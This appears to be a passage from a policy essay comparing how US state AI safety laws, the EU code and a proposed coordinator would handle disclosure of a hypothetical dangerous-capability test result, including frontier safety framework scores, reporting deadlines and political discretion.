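The state laws make large developers follow their own published safety frameworks, so what the laws require depends largely on what companies put in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

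These scores cover risk management as a whole and measure what companies wrote rather than their actions. But the vague wording Stelling and colleagues found also affects promises to share results. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and often did not say clearly who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

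Two promises from 2025 show how wording can affect whether a company tells the government about a dangerous model. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's baseline. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aimed" to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Anthropic's promise depended on a decision the company had to make anyway. Google DeepMind could conclude that it had reduced the risk enough and tell nobody, which might be reasonable but would be hard for an outsider to check.

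The laws may also discourage firm promises. A developer that promises to tell the government within two days can be fined for breaking that promise, while one that promises to share information "as appropriate" runs little risk of a fine. The states do require developers to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days and justify them, so outsiders can at least see when a company has weakened a promise.

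### One finding under each set of rules

Suppose a government institute tests an unreleased model on 80 beginners, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Four of the 40 who have only internet search succeed (10%), compared with 14 of the 40 who also have the model (35%). The institute tells the developer the same day. The developer strengthens the model's safeguards and releases it 30 days later, and nobody has been harmed. Assume also that all the rules are in force and the coordinator in O'Brien and colleagues' plan works quickly.

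| Rules | Who else knows after one day | After 15 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' plan | The coordinator | The lead agency and selected defenders | The same, and the public only if someone chooses to publish |
| California and New York | Nobody | Nobody | Perhaps the public, from the developer's launch summary |
| Illinois | Nobody | Nobody | The same, and perhaps an auditor |
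| EU code | Nobody | Nobody | The EU's AI Office, from the developer's model report, and perhaps the public |

The state reporting deadlines do not apply here because the finding is not an incident. The public is most likely to learn about it from the launch summary, which must cover the developer's own risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could mention that the institute had tested the model and then summarise its own, milder results. But it could not safely claim that the model gave beginners little help, because the ban on misleading statements would apply.

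If the developer kept the model in-house, it would not have to publish a launch summary. California's quarterly reports cover risks from a developer's internal use, so they might not mention the danger of beginners outside the company misusing the model either. DNA synthesis companies could then go a year without hearing about the finding, while other developers' models approached the same level of capability.

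The rules would require much faster reporting after a disaster. If someone used the released model to make a chemical weapon that seriously injured 60 people, the developer would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it, and California within 15 days of discovering it. The developer would also report to European authorities within 15 days at most if the code covered the injuries. By then the public would probably know about the attack from the news, but not about the earlier test.

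### Deadlines and unchecked results

A deadline for publishing test results would close this gap, but it could also force an institute to publish before it had checked its work. In the invented trial, the 25-point increase has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true increase could plausibly be between 8 and 42 points. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 16 and 34 points, but recruiting and supervising the 240 extra beginners could easily take longer than 15 days.

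Evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that more time and better access would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. A 15-day limit would often expire just as UK AISI's experts began to follow up a worrying score.

Incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois let developers amend their first reports, and the EU code expects regular updates. An institute could likewise publish "an increase of 25 points, plausibly between 8 and 42, with further tests under way" and revise it later. Some journalists would report only the 25-point figure, but a DNA synthesis company that read the full sentence would learn that even the low end of the range deserved attention.

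A deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An institute under a similar rule could delay publication by ordering one more check before it formally accepted its result. A deadline that started when the last participant finished the trial would be harder to postpone.

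A strict deadline might also lead companies to refuse testing for fear of publication, since the state laws don't require developers to let government institutes test their models. A company might also avoid running its own tests if a bad result would trigger a duty to report. A deadline for outside test results would therefore work best alongside a duty to allow testing, which would be much harder to get through a legislature.

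### Discretion and political control

Without a deadline, someone has to decide when it is safe to publish, and that person may have motives other than safety. The state laws keep anything that would compromise public safety or national security out of the yearly reports. Those limits are sensible, but an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment could apply them too broadly. In June 2026 American officials reportedly halted CAISI's published evaluations simply by telling the centre to stop.

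O'Brien and colleagues wanted an impartial coordinator with funding and staff that kept it free of undue influence, but they preferred to put it inside the US government, where the White House could put pressure on it. A coordinator outside government, which they considered possible, would be safer from such pressure. But it might struggle to get classified information, and it could come to depend on the companies, as METR depends on them for access.

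The states could also lose some of their independence. California may let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require a report to the state. The developer might then report only to the federal government, and California's yearly summary could leave out the incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* avoids this by requiring the developer to send New York a copy of any federal report at the same time.

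Institutes still need some discretion, because a fixed date can't allow for a finding that would help attackers before anyone had a defence. CERT/CC makes exceptions to its software deadline for reasons like this, but it lists them in advance and applies them to the date of publication. A law for AI testing could similarly require an institute to publish its main finding by a fixed date but let it withhold the methods.

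Officials might still claim, and occasionally be right, that the finding itself is too dangerous to reveal. A legislative committee or a court could review such a claim in private every few months and order publication once the reason for secrecy no longer applies. Neither the three state laws nor the European code creates such a review.
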